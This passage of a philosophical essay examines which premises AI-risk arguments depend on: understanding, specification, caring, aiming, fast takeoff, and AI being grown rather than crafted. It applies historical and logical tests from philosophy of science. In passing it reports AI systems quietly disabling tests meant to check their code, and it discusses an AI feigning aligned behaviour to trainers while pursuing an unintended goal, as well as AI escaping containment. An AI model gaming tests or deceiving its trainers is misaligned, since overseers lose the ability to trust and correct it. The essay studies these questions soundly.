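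The text supports him here, since the pump does exactly what its user specified and the user specified the wrong thing. It is less clear that the essay has nothing to do with AI, because it opens by sorting genies into types, one of which isn't very powerful or intelligent, and later considers what a genie might do at "higher levels of genie intelligence". Barnett's argument doesn't depend on this. He takes the problem in the story to be getting "all the judgments you would make" into a wish. An ordinary person's brain contains those judgements, so he thinks a function that judged as well as an ordinary person would meet the essay's own standard.

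### Three premises and a fourth

The conclusion in dispute is that people will fail to make a superintelligent AI pursue human values. Critics and defenders have connected three premises with it:

- **Understanding:** A machine will not understand our values.
- **Specification:** We cannot write our values down in a usable form.
- **Caring:** A machine that understands our values will not thereby pursue them.

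The argument for AI risk depends on the premise that a machine can understand our values without caring about them. If understanding our values were enough to make a machine pursue them, any superintelligence that understood us would be safe without further work. The argument doesn't also need the premise that machines will fail to understand our values, because a machine could understand them perfectly and still ignore them.

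But the caring premise establishes very little by itself. It says that good values won't come free with intelligence, and developers might still instil them on purpose. A defender needs some reason to think they will fail. The specification premise supplies one, since developers who can't express what they want have nothing correct to instil. There is another possible reason:

- **Aiming:** Even with a correct specification, developers could not reliably make a machine pursue it.

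The specification premise is essential unless the premise pool contains the aiming premise. Soares relies on the aiming premise when he says, in a passage Barnett quotes, that the "lion's share" of the alignment problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than deciding what to point it at.

MIRI's defenders often cite the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett noticed that the genie does care about the utility function its programmers gave it, a rule that scores outcomes. It maximises that function exactly and doesn't care that they meant something else. In this argument, aiming works perfectly but the specification is wrong. The genie would have been safe if the programmers had written the right function, so the specification premise is essential to the 2013 argument, despite the essay's title.

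Soares gave both reasons in his 2017 talk. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a process by which a system learns values, and in making sure that the part that chooses actions is "correctly hooked up" to the result. So Barnett is right that MIRI didn't treat aiming as the only difficulty. But if either difficulty was enough to cause failure, the conclusion would still follow after one was solved.

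### What the older texts commit their authors to

| Premise | Does the conclusion need it? | Did MIRI's authors stake the conclusion on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | No | No, they repeatedly denied it |
| Specification | Only if the aiming premise is unavailable | They argued from it, but the passages quoted don't clearly show that they staked the conclusion on it |
| Caring | Yes, if the machine understands our values | Very nearly, since they used it to answer an objection that would otherwise defeat their case |

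Earlier arguments clearly allowed that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it. In the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI added in its 2017 technical agenda that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still see nothing wrong with contraceptives. These arguments also relied heavily on the caring premise. Bensinger uses it in his essay to answer the objection that a clever enough machine could simply work out what we want and do it. If that objection were right, little of his argument would remain.

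The evidence on specification is mixed. Soares wrote in the same 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". The 2017 agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine. Yudkowsky once listed five theses, including the complexity of human value, and derived from them that a friendly AI would be much harder to build than an unfriendly one. These sources use the premise in a published argument, which is better evidence that it is essential than emphasis, but weaker evidence than a statement that the conclusion fails without it.

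The agenda's next paragraph says that nobody can program a rule that picks out cats in pictures, but people can build a system that learns to recognise cats, and a system might learn human values the same way. So the agenda's strongest claim is about writing values out by hand. Language models haven't refuted that claim, since nobody wrote out GPT-4's moral judgements. They are relevant to the broader claim that people couldn't get a usable statement of human values by *any* safe method in time. MIRI's texts call getting such a statement hard, but none of those quoted here calls it impossible.

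The passage closest to an outright commitment comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment. The page, which Barnett assumes Yudkowsky wrote, describes a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". According to the page, "this probably solves the whole problem", because a superintelligence would be good at finding out the state of the universe. If "the whole problem" means alignment, the author was saying that a good enough specification would remove most of the danger. But the passage begins with "the central problem of value identification", so "the whole problem" may mean only that one. Barnett isn't sure which reading is right. And the function returns our true notion of value "in all its glory", which is more than an average person's judgement.

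### Have language models solved specification?

Even if MIRI had committed itself entirely to the specification premise, Barnett would still have to show that language models undermine it. In his first reply, Yudkowsky says critics miss a step in his argument, which is that getting anything into an AI's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and more so when the thing is complicated.

A commenter under Barnett's post proposed the answer that human values may be complicated, but the very short instruction "ask GPT what's good" now points to them. Barnett accepted this as roughly his own view. A defender objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model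 could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. This is a good answer to the phone example, but it assumes that developers know how to make the rest of the AI follow the part that understands values, which is the same aiming problem.

Soares thinks that GPT-4's answers aren't in the right form to connect to a superintelligent optimiser. A powerful system that searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest might find one that GPT-4 rated wrongly. Barnett partly agrees. He expects that pushing a human-level specification to the extreme could produce "weird bugs", and hopes that millions of well-aligned AIs of about human ability would help fix them. Whether specification has become easy therefore depends on what the specification is for, since one that is good enough to train a useful assistant may not be good enough for a superintelligence to maximise.

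Language models have not shown that human values are simple, either. Martin Randall, another commenter, points out that Yudkowsky's early essays traced human values to the genome, so the values had to be less complicated than the genome. Randall estimates that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome, so it is no surprise that it has room for human values. He agrees with Barnett that people have learned something important since 2007, but he thinks it affects only part of one of the 43 items in *AGI Ruin*.

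The aiming premise needs its own argument, and one defender offered one. The defender argued that an AI's false beliefs show up as bad predictions. A flaw that prevented it from learning human psychology would probably hurt its astrophysics too. Bad preferences don't show up this way, because an AI that doesn't value human welfare can predict the stars just as well. A critic replied that developers can put bad preferences at a disadvantage by penalising bad behaviour throughout training. The defender answered that an AI might want something unrelated, such as to calculate digits of pi, and believe that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get it. It would behave exactly like an AI with the intended goal, so training would have nothing to correct. This example shows that good behaviour can come from an unintended goal, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

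Barnett's supporters also object that "caring" has become too hard to observe. Language models, they say, not only know what users want but do it. In a restatement a year later, Barnett made this his main point, arguing that people around 2015 imagined an AI that would follow its instructions too literally, whereas language models usually follow them as intended. They don't always, though. *Contra Collier on IABIED* mentions AI systems that quietly disable the tests meant to check their code, against the programmer's wishes. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, grants that current models do care about our preferences but says that the problem was always to make *powerful* AIs care *robustly*. He says he would change his mind if there were models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, even without extra filters.

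Barnett wants a similar statement from Yudkowsky. He suggests that Yudkowsky may always have expected the trouble to start far above GPT-4's level, which would be consistent with everything seen so far. He asks whether Yudkowsky's theory could still be true if a model matched the best 1% of people at long computer tasks, followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down. A clear answer would commit Yudkowsky in a way that the older texts don't.

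### Believing a premise and resting a conclusion on it

A more plausible version of the understanding premise is that machines won't understand our values until it is too late. As one commenter lays out the reasoning, a machine must understand our values before it can care about them, and it must be very capable to understand them. But a very capable machine that doesn't yet care about our values is deadly. If so, people have to install the values before the machine can help specify them, which makes specification far harder. Language models are a counterexample, because they understand a good deal about human values and aren't yet deadly.

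Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky believed something like this. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. But a commenter who looked up the 2010 exchange found that it was about how quickly AI would advance. The writer had compared AI with chess programs, which took a few decades to go from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters. He doubted that AI would take as long to go from understanding English to controlling the world, and that forecast could still come true.

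Even if Yudkowsky was sure in 2010 that machines would understand language only at the very end, as the critics claim, that wouldn't show that his conclusion depended on it. Someone may believe that a bank will fail and also that its director is dishonest. If she has read the accounts and seen that the bank can't pay its debts, she would expect it to fail under an honest director too. Quoting her opinion of the director, however often she repeated it, wouldn't reveal whether her prediction depended on it. To show that it did, a critic needs a sentence that connects the two beliefs, such as "if the director were honest, I'd leave my money there".

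One defender asks what Yudkowsky would have said in 2008 if he had learned that machines would master language many years before superintelligence. The defender is fairly sure Yudkowsky wouldn't have thought this solved a major part of the problem. A passage from that time could settle the question if its author considered early language understanding and said how much safer it would make us. For the specification premise, the decisive passage would be one where the author said what he expected to happen if he were given a function that judged outcomes as well as an ordinary person. If he still expected disaster, the defenders would be right about what he had committed himself to, but if he expected to be safe, Barnett's case would be stronger than Barnett claims. The quotations that the two sides exchanged in 2023 don't include either passage.

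Defenders have offered their own memories instead. One vouches for Yudkowsky and Soares after working with them for ten years. Another estimates that their views have barely changed since 2016, but says they never explained the important parts clearly and relied on "leaky analogies". Bensinger concedes that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal its developers train it for. These memories may be accurate, but they are weak evidence under the prior-commitment test because readers in 2016 had only the texts. One reviewer of the dispute adds that someone who reads the old essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone, even their author, who remembers them from 2008.

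### Grown or crafted

Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a case where older texts help show whether an argument depends on a premise. The book's second chapter emphasises that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up a training process from which the system's abilities emerge, whereas traditional programmers write the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to expect strange values that nobody chose, since people who grow an AI can't enter ethics by hand. But Collier points out that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people *would* craft AI.

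Someone who held a conclusion while believing the opposite of a premise can't have based the conclusion on that premise. In 2006, Yudkowsky thought his premises supported the conclusion that AIs would have strange values, and "AIs are grown" was not among them. If he still accepts all of those premises, he doesn't need the new one to reach that conclusion. A supporter of the logical-dependence test can accept this use of history because it concerns which premises the conclusion requires.

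The inference can fail if the 2006 argument used the assumption that people would craft AI. Yudkowsky no longer believes that, so he may have lost the old argument and need the new one. It depends on whether he has good reasons for both of these claims:

- If people craft an AI, its values will be wrong.
- If people grow an AI, its values will be wrong.

Someone who can defend both claims doesn't have to know how people will build AI, but someone who can defend only the claim about grown AI needs the premise that AIs are grown. We can't tell from the dates alone which position Yudkowsky is in. We would also expect these dates from an author who always finds a way to the same conclusion, and Collier suspects something of this kind when she calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

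By Collier's account, the older argument was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If so, how people built the earlier system hardly matters. Harms disagrees: "To my memory this was never the argument." As he remembers it, nobody knew how to encode the right values by hand, or how to encode a process that would arrive at them. He recalls some work on keeping values stable during self-improvement, but no time when this was Yudkowsky's only concern. If Harms is right, the old argument doesn't automatically apply to AI that is grown rather than crafted, and the book needs the new chapter more than it would on Collier's version. His account also supports Barnett, since not knowing how to encode the right values is at least partly a problem of specification. The essays of 2006 could settle whether Collier or Harms is right, if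 they include the reason a crafted AI would end up with the wrong values.

Collier expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that the basic danger doesn't depend on how people build AI, and she asks why they then discuss current systems so much in their book. Harms answers that this is exactly their view, and he gives four reasons for the discussion. It shows that they know the technology, gives general readers something familiar to think about, makes clear how little researchers understand of what happens inside these systems, and explains which tools developers have for aligning them. The first two reasons are about presentation, and the argument would lose nothing if the examples were wrong. The third bears on the argument itself, since Harms says that this ignorance isn't the only reason alignment is hard but is "a massive one" for the AIs people build today.

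A premise can add a lot of support without being essential. A reply from MIRI's side to Barnett calls the rise of deep learning, the method now used to grow AIs, "a huge update against alignment success" because its results are so opaque. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster is 90% likely if people craft AI and 99% likely if they grow it. Growing it then makes the odds of disaster 11 times higher (99:1 rather than 9:1). But disaster is likely either way, so the premise, like fast takeoff, is essential only to a stronger conclusion, such as that disaster is at least 95% likely. A book that argues for near-certainty may therefore need it.

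Using the premise as support also opens it to objections that would not matter if it were only an illustration. Collier argues that growing AI may make its values *less* strange, because developers grow it from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. The book's online supplement responds in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* It grants that human concepts might become tangled up in an AI's drives, but says that caring in exactly the right way is "a narrow target".

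That phrase resembles the old claim that human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong, but Yudkowsky now gives the claim less weight. In a 2025 remark that Harms reports, he says the claim gets little emphasis in the book because current technology is too crude to produce an AI whose values nearly match ours. He used to describe an AI that valued love, happiness and honour but left out music and freedom. He now expects training to get some values roughly right in familiar situations, but he expects the AI to pursue something very different once it has other options.

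## Testing the argument as it stood before the evidence

The disputes over takeoff and human values both involve old texts and disagreement about what follows from them. This suggests combining the two tests by applying the logical-dependence test to an argument published before the evidence came in, rather than to the best argument a defender can assemble today.

Under the combined test, a premise is essential to the version of an argument made before the contrary evidence appeared if, without it, that version's other premises no longer support the conclusion as strongly as the author claimed.

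Applying the test takes five steps:

1. Choose a text from before the evidence.
2. Write down its conclusion, including how probable the author said it was.
3. List the premise pool, meaning every premise that the text gives for the conclusion and any unstated premise that its reasoning needs.
4. Delete the disputed premise and every premise that entails it, but keep any weaker claim that it contains and that the evidence leaves standing.
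5. Check whether what remains supports the conclusion as strongly as the author said.

An example from Vickers shows why the fourth step keeps weaker claims. Someone predicts that a crowded lift won't move because its load is 50 kg too heavy, when it is really 30 kg too heavy. Her premise is false, but her prediction needed only the weaker claim that the load was too heavy.

Similarly, an author who wrote that AI would rise from below human ability to far above it within weeks also committed herself to the weaker claim that this would take less than a year. If the rise takes six months, her stated premise is false but the weaker claim is true. Whether the weaker claim saves her argument depends on her other premises. Any excess load will stop the lift, but six months may give developers time that a few weeks would not. Her argument survives if she wrote that finding dangerous mistakes would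 take developers at least five years, but not if she wrote only that they can't find them in a few weeks.

A premise can entail claims that aren't weaker versions of it. *It's April* entails both *It's spring* and *It's April or the streets are wet*. According to *The historical challenge to realism and essential deployment*, only the claim about spring is part of the claim about April, because the other one brings in a new subject. For the same reason, the premise considered earlier, that either the rise will take only weeks or dangerous mistakes will remain anyway, isn't a weaker version of the premise that the rise will take only weeks. It follows from that premise, but a defender who keeps it is adding a claim about mistakes that the original didn't contain.

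### Why each test needs the other

The logical-dependence test draws on a pool of available premises, but it doesn't specify when they must have been available, which is a question of historical fact. Psillos's criterion also doesn't specify when a replacement must be available. Lyons points out that the criterion can be applied without hindsight if "available" means available when the scientist made the prediction. The combined test similarly counts a substitute premise only if it was available before the contrary evidence appeared.

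Vickers also relies on history, although his criterion is about logic, because applying it requires knowing how the scientist reasoned. Any claim P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is, so someone could choose a Q that lets the derivation go through and then claim that P was never needed. Vickers replies that this follows only if P contributed to the original derivation *because* it entails "P or Q". P can't have contributed in that way if Q played no part in the scientist's reasoning.

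The prior-commitment test has the opposite gap, because a list of what an author believed doesn't show what each belief contributed. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who accepted the caloric theory, predicted the speed of sound in air. He assumed that a sound wave compresses the air, releasing stored caloric that warms it. A historian who recorded only what Laplace believed would probably call caloric essential. Psillos argues that the derivation needs only the claim that compression releases heat, whatever heat is. Checking his claim requires working through the derivation. Lyons takes the case as evidence that scientists don't limit their beliefs to what their predictions require.

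The historical half of the combined test is also checkable. Lyons argues that claims about what a text contains are testable, and in one way easier to test than many scientific claims, because a person can read a whole text but can't observe every particle in the universe. If a critic says that before 2015 an author described no route to disaster without a fast takeoff, a single passage could prove her wrong, so she should name the texts she searched.

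### A logical criterion that works in advance

Peters wants a criterion that people could have used at the time, because of Stanford's worry about hindsight. He also wants it to be logical in form, because successful theories differ too much for any one kind of claim to be essential in all of them. Some realists, for instance, believe only a theory's equations, but molecular biologists have made successful predictions with little mathematics by assuming that molecules fit together like a lock and key. Peters therefore considers only how a theory's claims relate to one another. Similarly, a critic of AI risk arguments shouldn't decide before reading a text that its claims about speed must be the important ones.

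For Peters, a theory's essential claims are the ones that unify its successes. To find them, he starts with a list of the theory's confirmed results. He then adds each theoretical claim that entails more of the list than people needed to construct the claim, and repeats this until no further claim qualifies.

Fresnel's theory of light illustrates Peters's criterion. The list begins with observations, such as how much light a glass surface reflects. Fresnel's equations for reflection and refraction and his account of polarised light qualify because each yields more confirmed results than went into it. The claim that light is a transverse wave, one that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, qualifies next because it yields both the equations and the account of polarised light. The ether doesn't qualify, because it yields no further confirmed result. If experimenters had found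 that the measured speed of light varied with the direction of the measuring device, Peters would have included the ether. Someone could have applied his criterion in the nineteenth century, because it requires only the evidence available at the time and no later theory.

The proposal only partly applies to AI risk arguments, because it starts from confirmed results and these arguments have few. Consider the premise that training often gives AI systems goals their developers didn't intend. Some observations support it, such as those of the systems mentioned earlier that quietly disable the tests meant to check their code, so it might qualify. The premises that takeoff will be fast and that some AI system will be impossible to contain wouldn't. But this shows only which premises observations support so far, and an argument for human disempowerment might need all three.

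A test that called a premise essential if many of an author's conclusions followed from it, rather than many confirmed results, would favour sweeping premises. For example, almost every conclusion in the literature follows from the claim that AI will be able to do anything. In physics, such a sweeping claim would soon produce false predictions, but the conclusions of AI risk arguments are mostly about events that haven't happened.

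The result also depends on how an author words her premises. Peters admits that one can replace any claim P with two claims, Q and "if Q, then P", after which Q seems to unify everything that P did. He replies that every existing account of confirmation has this problem. Suppose an author's later reasoning depends only on the claim that AI systems will have dangerous goals. She could make fast takeoff look central by replacing that claim with "takeoff will be fast" and "if takeoff is fast, AI systems will have dangerous goals".

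Still, users of the combined test can borrow two ideas from Peters. They can apply the test to all of a text's conclusions together, so that they notice when one premise supports several of them. They can also check whether a substitute premise implies anything besides the conclusion a defender added it to restore. If it doesn't, she has gained nothing beyond what she assumed.

### What a late statement shows

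Suppose the combined test shows that fast takeoff was essential to an author's old argument, and she now argues for the same conclusion without assuming fast takeoff. Critics may say that the timing of the new argument counts against her.

This resembles the dispute over whether a theory gains more support from predicting unknown facts than from explaining known ones. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) calls the view that it does "the predictivist thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Maher's well-known example in favour of this thesis. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads on the last toss, but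 most people would trust the second person's prediction far more, because that person seems to have a reliable method.

Others have denied that timing matters. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what strengthens the hypothesis, so a lucky guess gains no support from having been made early.

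The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself, from weak predictivism, the view that it is a sign of something else that matters. Weak predictivism is enough to give dates some weight in disputes about AI risk, because the date of an argument may be evidence about whether its premises are true, even though it can't make them true.

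A case is *sound* if its premises are true and support the conclusion to the stated degree. Suppose someone starts out giving even odds that there is a sound case for the conclusion that doesn't assume fast takeoff. If there is one, authors will probably find it early, since they have been thinking about the subject for years. Otherwise, somebody may still publish a case that only looks sound, most likely after the evidence has created a need for it.

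| | Published before the evidence | Published only afterwards | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this if a sound case exists | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Chance of this for a purported case if no sound one exists | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Resulting probability that a sound case exists | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Because the starting odds are even, each figure in the bottom row is the top figure divided by the sum of the two above it:

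Early: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

Late: 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

An early statement therefore raises the probability of a sound case from 50% to 75%, and a late one lowers it to about 41%.

But the probability has already fallen to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%, when the evidence comes in and nobody has yet published a case without fast takeoff. The late statement then raises it to 41%, so a critic who treats the new case as a further embarrassment for the author is mistaken. Her earlier silence counted against her, and the new case partly offsets that.

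It would be worse if the defender claimed to have had the new case all along. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate over prediction, discusses a scientist whose misbehaviour seems to affect how well her results support her theory. A natural explanation is that she is pretending to have more support than she has. Similarly, a defender who presents a late case as an early one asks readers to accept 75% when the dates justify 41%.

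The dates in this example are also a rough substitute for the author's reasons. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) notes that early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by time. Later writers often ask instead whether the theorist used the data to build the theory. Someone who publishes her first paper on AI risk after the evidence, and who never believed in fast takeoff, has no earlier conclusion to rescue. Readers have less reason to discount her argument than that of an author who is replacing a failed premise.

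### When readers can check the case themselves

The date of a case matters less as readers become better able to check it. Suppose that experts examine the new case and that a very careful check approves 98% of sound cases and 2% of unsound ones. A weak check, where the experts have little to go on except their own judgement, approves 60% of sound cases and 40% of unsound ones. These are the probabilities after the case passes:

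| | Early statement | Late statement |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 75% | 41% |
| Weak check | 82% | 51% |
| Very careful check | 99% | 97% |

Timing makes a difference of only about two percentage points after the very careful check, but more than thirty after the weak one. Readers can ignore the date when judging validity because they can fully check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which they can't do for a claim about whether people will be able to contain an AI system that nobody has built.

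Data can strongly support a hypothesis even when someone built it to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Colin Howson. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among her draws. She took this hypothesis directly from the data, and by ordinary statistical standards they support it very well. It makes no difference whether she thought of the figure earlier, because her method left only one number to fill in and the draws determined it.

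An author who revises an AI risk argument usually has more freedom. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only if it doesn't guard against overfitting, which means matching accidents of the data so closely that the theory does badly on new cases. Arguments built from estimated probabilities can be abused in a related way. For example, raising each of six premises from 60% to 70% multiplies their product by about two and a half, from about 4.7% to about 11.8%, though few readers would object to any one of the changes. An author who has just lost a premise could restore her old total this way without noticing. Estimates she published before the evidence appeared can't have been adjusted in response to it.

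When a premise is hard to check, readers also rely on who accepts it. *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a book in which the philosopher Eric Barnes argues that people evaluating a hypothesis should consider whether others have endorsed it. If several researchers agreed, before the takeoff evidence appeared, that nobody could contain a very capable AI, their agreement is some evidence for the premise. It is weaker evidence if they all came to this view just after they needed it.

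### A rule of symmetry

The combined test requires an old text, and sometimes no text settles what an author thought a premise was worth. There is also a rule that applies to what people say now:

**Anyone who calls a premise inessential when it looks false may not claim credit for the conclusion if the premise proves true.**

The rule follows from the earlier point that learning a premise is true can raise an estimate only if learning it was false would have lowered it. So a defender who says a slow takeoff wouldn't weaken her case for disaster can't treat a fast takeoff as strengthening it.

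Likewise, critics who say that a slow takeoff badly damages the argument must agree that a fast one would support it.

The gain and the loss needn't be the same size, though. In the earlier example, someone who gave a fast takeoff an 80% chance put the risk of disaster at 86%. Proof of a fast takeoff would raise her estimate by 9 percentage points, to 95%, and proof of a slow one would lower it by 36, to 50%. Authors who are confident of a premise have much more to lose from its refutation than to gain from its confirmation, which may be one reason they are tempted to call it inessential afterwards.

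Under this rule, a defender may still say that fast takeoff isn't essential to the claim that AI *could* disempower humanity but does support the claim that it *probably will*. This is consistent as long as she accepts that a slow takeoff counts against the stronger claim. If she predicted a fast takeoff and one occurs, she may also take credit for the forecast. That success is a reason to trust her next forecast, but she can't present it as direct evidence for a conclusion that she said didn't depend on speed.

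If Yudkowsky's arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, as Collier reports him saying, then seeing AI go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in two months would give him little or no new reason to expect extinction, even though many people would see it as vindicating him. His 2022 warning that rapid gains could break many safety measures at once suggests that he thinks speed adds some risk. He can hold both views if he thinks disaster is, say, 97% likely after slow gains and 99% likely after rapid ones. A rapid rise should then raise his estimate by two percentage points at most.

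The same event should change Collier's view much more. She thinks the book's case for certain doom is very hard to believe without a radical discontinuity, so if one occurred, she would have to take that case more seriously. Christiano's position, that a fast takeoff would add to a danger that exists anyway, already satisfies the rule. He can count a fast takeoff as bad news and a slow one as good news without giving up his conclusion either way.

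People may need the rule soon. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress had not yet reached the point where it would sustain its own acceleration. If later measurements show that it has, some people who called takeoff speed irrelevant will probably cite those measurements as proof that the danger is real. Readers can then look up what those people wrote when progress appeared slow.

### Hard cases for the combined test

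The result of the combined test can depend on which text is tested. Fast takeoff would probably be essential to Yudkowsky's 2008 case against Hanson, but it would not be essential to his claim in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first critical try is fatal. Choosing the earliest text holds an author to a first draft, and the most famous text may be a popular summary that leaves out many of the premises. The fairest choice is usually the latest full statement of the argument published before the evidence appeared.

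Evidence about takeoff arrived gradually, however, so no single date separates the texts written before it from those written after. An author writing in 2022 may already have noticed that AI was improving more smoothly than people had expected, and may have changed her argument to fit. A critic can at best test several texts from different dates and report where the result changes. Which text to test also depends on why someone is asking. If a foundation gave money because of a book published in 2014, it should test that book, even if the author had a better argument by 2020.

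*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out too late to show how the argument stood before there was evidence about how long AI would take to cross the range of human ability. But it was published before anyone could know how quickly AI will improve beyond that range, so readers can write down its premise pool now, before evidence on this arrives. Zvi's short list of premises would be a reasonable place to start.

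Combining premises from authors who disagree can produce an argument that none of them made. One author might expect a slow takeoff and think disaster would be 20% likely after it, while another expects a fast takeoff and thinks disaster would be 95% likely after that. A careless defender could take the slow takeoff from one and the 95% from the other, then wrongly claim that researchers had long had a case for near-certain disaster without a fast takeoff. A pool should contain only premises that at least one author was willing to hold together.

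Unstated premises are harder to deal with. According to *The historical challenge to realism and essential deployment*, Laplace's contemporaries took it for granted that a gas can warm up without outside heat only if it already contains hidden heat, and that only a material substance can be hidden in another in this way. Given these assumptions, the claim that compression releases heat from the air seemed to entail that it releases caloric, so they couldn't have removed caloric from the theory and kept the rest.

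An AI risk argument can have the same structure. Suppose an author wrote in 2008 that some misaligned AI would be impossible to contain, and assumed without saying so that only an AI that arrived suddenly could escape containment. Together these claims imply a fast takeoff, so if evidence refutes fast takeoff, she has to give up one of them. She can still argue for risk from an uncontainable AI if she drops the unstated assumption, but she has no argument left if she drops the claim about containment. Her text doesn't settle which she should have kept, so the combined test has no clear result.

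Authors can sometimes find out in advance that a premise is stronger than they need. Bohr predicted the colours of light given off by ionised helium from the assumption that electrons move in certain permitted orbits, each with a fixed energy. The prediction requires only the fixed energies, and Vickers thinks Bohr could have noticed this even if he was unable to imagine electrons with fixed energies and no orbits. Vickers suggests going through the premises of a derivation one at a time and asking whether each matters only because it entails something weaker. An author who did this for an AI risk argument might discover that she needed only a rise too quick for developers to correct their mistakes, not the specific figure of a few weeks.

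*The historical challenge to realism and essential deployment* is less optimistic. Some assumptions are too familiar for anyone to notice, so people can never be certain, beforehand or afterwards, that a premise is essential. But finding out later that a premise was unnecessary needn't involve the circular reasoning that Stanford describes. Physicists could learn that heat isn't a substance and see from this alone that Laplace hadn't needed caloric. Similarly, someone might show, without relying on the evidence about takeoff, that an AI could escape human control gradually. The containment route would then have been sound in 2008 even though the author didn't realise it.

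A late statement is less suspicious if an assumption that everyone shared kept people from seeing the argument, because few would then have found it early even if it was sound. Suppose that if a sound case exists, the chance that it is stated early is 0.2, late 0.75 and never 0.05. If none exists, the chances that a purported case is stated are 0.05 early, 0.65 late and 0.3 never. A late statement then *raises* the probability of a sound case from 50% to about 54%. A defender who appeals to such an assumption should be able to name it and show that people at the time made it.

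Finally, the combined test treats many real improvements as new arguments. If an author drops fast takeoff and argues instead from competition between companies, her old argument has failed under this test, because her new premises aren't weaker versions of the old one. By the same standard, Maxwell's theory of light failed when physicists gave up the ether, although they rightly kept his equations. This may seem unfair to authors who improve their arguments for good reasons, and it could discourage them from admitting changes.

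Calling an argument new means its author can't count the old argument among her successes, but it isn't a criticism of the new one. An author who doesn't want a future revision to look like a retreat can publish now how likely she thinks disaster is if takeoff is slow, and why.
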